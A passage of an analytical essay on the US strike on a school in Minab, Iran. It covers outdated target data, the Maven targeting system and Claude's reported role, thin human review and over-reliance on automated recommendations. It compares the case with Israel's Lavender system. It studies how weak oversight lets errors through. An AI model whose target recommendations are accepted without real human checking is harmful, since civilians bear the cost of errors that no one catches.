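Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report cited by Middle East Eye. The agency's main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, adds that its automated replacement is years late. The US Government Accountability Office had already flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

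The database listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff fed that entry, with other candidates, into Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. Torpey takes this account from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to officials involved in the inquiry. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not independently select or remove targets. Both accounts could be true if a person had already put the site on a list and Maven then ranked it. Maven's logs would show whether its ranking made any difference.

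Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows that Claude handled the Minab site.

#### What reviewers saw and what they missed

The imagery used was seven years old, according to the New York Times report cited by The Decoder, which would date it to about 2019. But a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, so the imagery's age can't fully explain the failure. Perhaps the military's picture was less clear, or nobody examined it closely. Albergotti's sources also suggest that reviewers had little reason to doubt the label if they didn't compare newer images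 with older ones.

Some Maven users expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, although Torpey notes that it is unclear why they expected this. They may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that a record was sound, as people in the laboratory did when an aid gave no alert.

The most important contrary information was a 2019 note in which an analyst recorded changes at the site. The note was in a tool that had no connection to the target database, and the people who built the strike plan never saw it. Approving the school was a commission error, but it resulted from an omission, because the process gave reviewers the old label without the note that contradicted it. Reading the file more carefully would not have revealed the note, though an internet search would probably have found the school.

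#### Time and the chance to refuse

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for additional confirmation. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

These figures don't give the review time per target, because much of the review happened beforehand. Albergotti writes that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The number of reviewers is not public.

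According to Bloomberg's sources, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and such teams across the Defense Department had lost about 90% of their staff. One person checking 1,000 targets in 48 hours without sleep would have had less than three minutes for each, while ten people sharing the work would have had almost half an hour. Nobody from any of these teams reviewed the site before the launch. A full team might not have reviewed it either, or might have missed the school if it had.

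The reviewers' chance to refuse a target is the least documented part of the process. Military lawyers check the target list, and former officials told Albergotti that they would have removed a site identified as a school. Target vetting, an optional step, checks the accuracy of the intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it. None of these accounts gives the number of targets that reviewers rejected or postponed, which would show whether a reviewer with doubts could hold up one target while the administration was demanding an overwhelming opening attack.

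### Over-reliance on AI, or a bad list?

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime", as Klare reports. Albergotti's sources that month blamed the people who compile target lists over many years. They argued that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while this was a fixed site chosen in advance. They also argued that AI might well have detected the new walls or found the school online.

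In September, officials involved in the inquiry gave Bloomberg a different emphasis, describing over-reliance on Maven as one of several failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The two accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People left the wrong label in the database, and nobody has produced evidence that AI invented it. The later account concerns why nobody caught the label. Software can work as designed and still contribute to the failure if it presents an old record as a recommendation that looks certain and its users think it has checked the record. The evidence for the bad label is stronger, because several outlets reported it independently and it matches the satellite images. The claim that users relied too much on the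 software depends on a few anonymous officials, who may have reasons to blame a contractor's product, just as Palantir has reasons to blame the data.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) holds the institution responsible. By her figures, a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and another strike in the country in 2021 killed 10 civilians. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". These earlier strikes are a good reason not to treat Minab as a new kind of failure merely because the process included AI.

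### The unpublished inquiry and the changes since

KEYT reported that the investigators' findings reached Central Command in April. A Central Command official attributed the delay to the need to look further into failures that went back years. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers wanted the findings published. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was continuing.

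The report was still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but we still wouldn't know what that person knew when deciding. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) began a legal analysis on 17 November, based on the available evidence.

The UN mission, which also worked without public findings from the Pentagon, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond mere negligence". The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

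Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have meanwhile made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the official databases. Analysts also get more public information, and planned targets go through a stricter review before a strike.

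A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but nobody can calculate their recall without knowing how many they missed. The changes may also lead users to trust unflagged records even more, because users now have a clear reason to expect Maven to flag stale ones, which they lacked before the strike. Central Command could test this by seeding the review with old records of sites that have since changed, then counting how many Maven flags and how many of the rest people catch.

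### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published journalist Yuval Abraham's report on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that staff could approve its selections without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the military had checked a random sample of several hundred selections and knew that about 10% were wrong.

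The military denied using an AI system to identify or predict who is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

If the officers' figures are right, checking the whole list would have taken about 206 hours, and roughly 3,700 of the people on it were wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is a man doesn't test whether the selection was correct, and it catches almost none of those errors because a male civilian passes.

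The officers' accounts are specific and agree with one another, but neither they nor the military's denial is backed by public records. A rule requiring independent examination also doesn't mean that staff followed it. Logs could settle much of the dispute if they recorded how long each file stayed open, whether anyone opened the original intelligence and how many selections people rejected.

### How much one failure can prove

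Royal Majesty's grounding shows that officers can follow a wrong position for more than a day despite several warnings. The case gives no estimate of how often this happens, because nobody counted the ships whose officers noticed a similar fault in time. The Patriot cases have a partial count. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of major combat. Two shootings make about one per 20,000 flights, but Patriot batteries never misclassified most of those aircraft as missiles. The rate among those they did misclassify could be far higher.

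The same caution applies to Minab. One school among more than 1,000 targets doesn't mean that 0.1% of the targets were wrong, since only the most visible mistakes attract reporters. An independent team could check a random sample from the White House's count of 13,000 targets. Even if all 300 targets in such a sample were legitimate military sites, up to about 130 of the others could still have been wrong.

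Claims that a different design would have prevented a failure need even more care. A depth alarm set to three metres would have sounded on Royal Majesty, but the second officer might have ignored it, as he had already disregarded two sightings by his lookouts. A Patriot crew that waits longer before firing may avoid shooting down a friendly jet, but it may also be killed by a real missile. An automatic comparison with Google Maps would probably have flagged the school in Minab, but it might also flag so many legitimate targets that reviewers start dismissing its warnings, and it would miss a school that isn't on the map.

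A team can test such a proposal on old cases, excluding the one that prompted it, using reviewers who don't know the outcomes.
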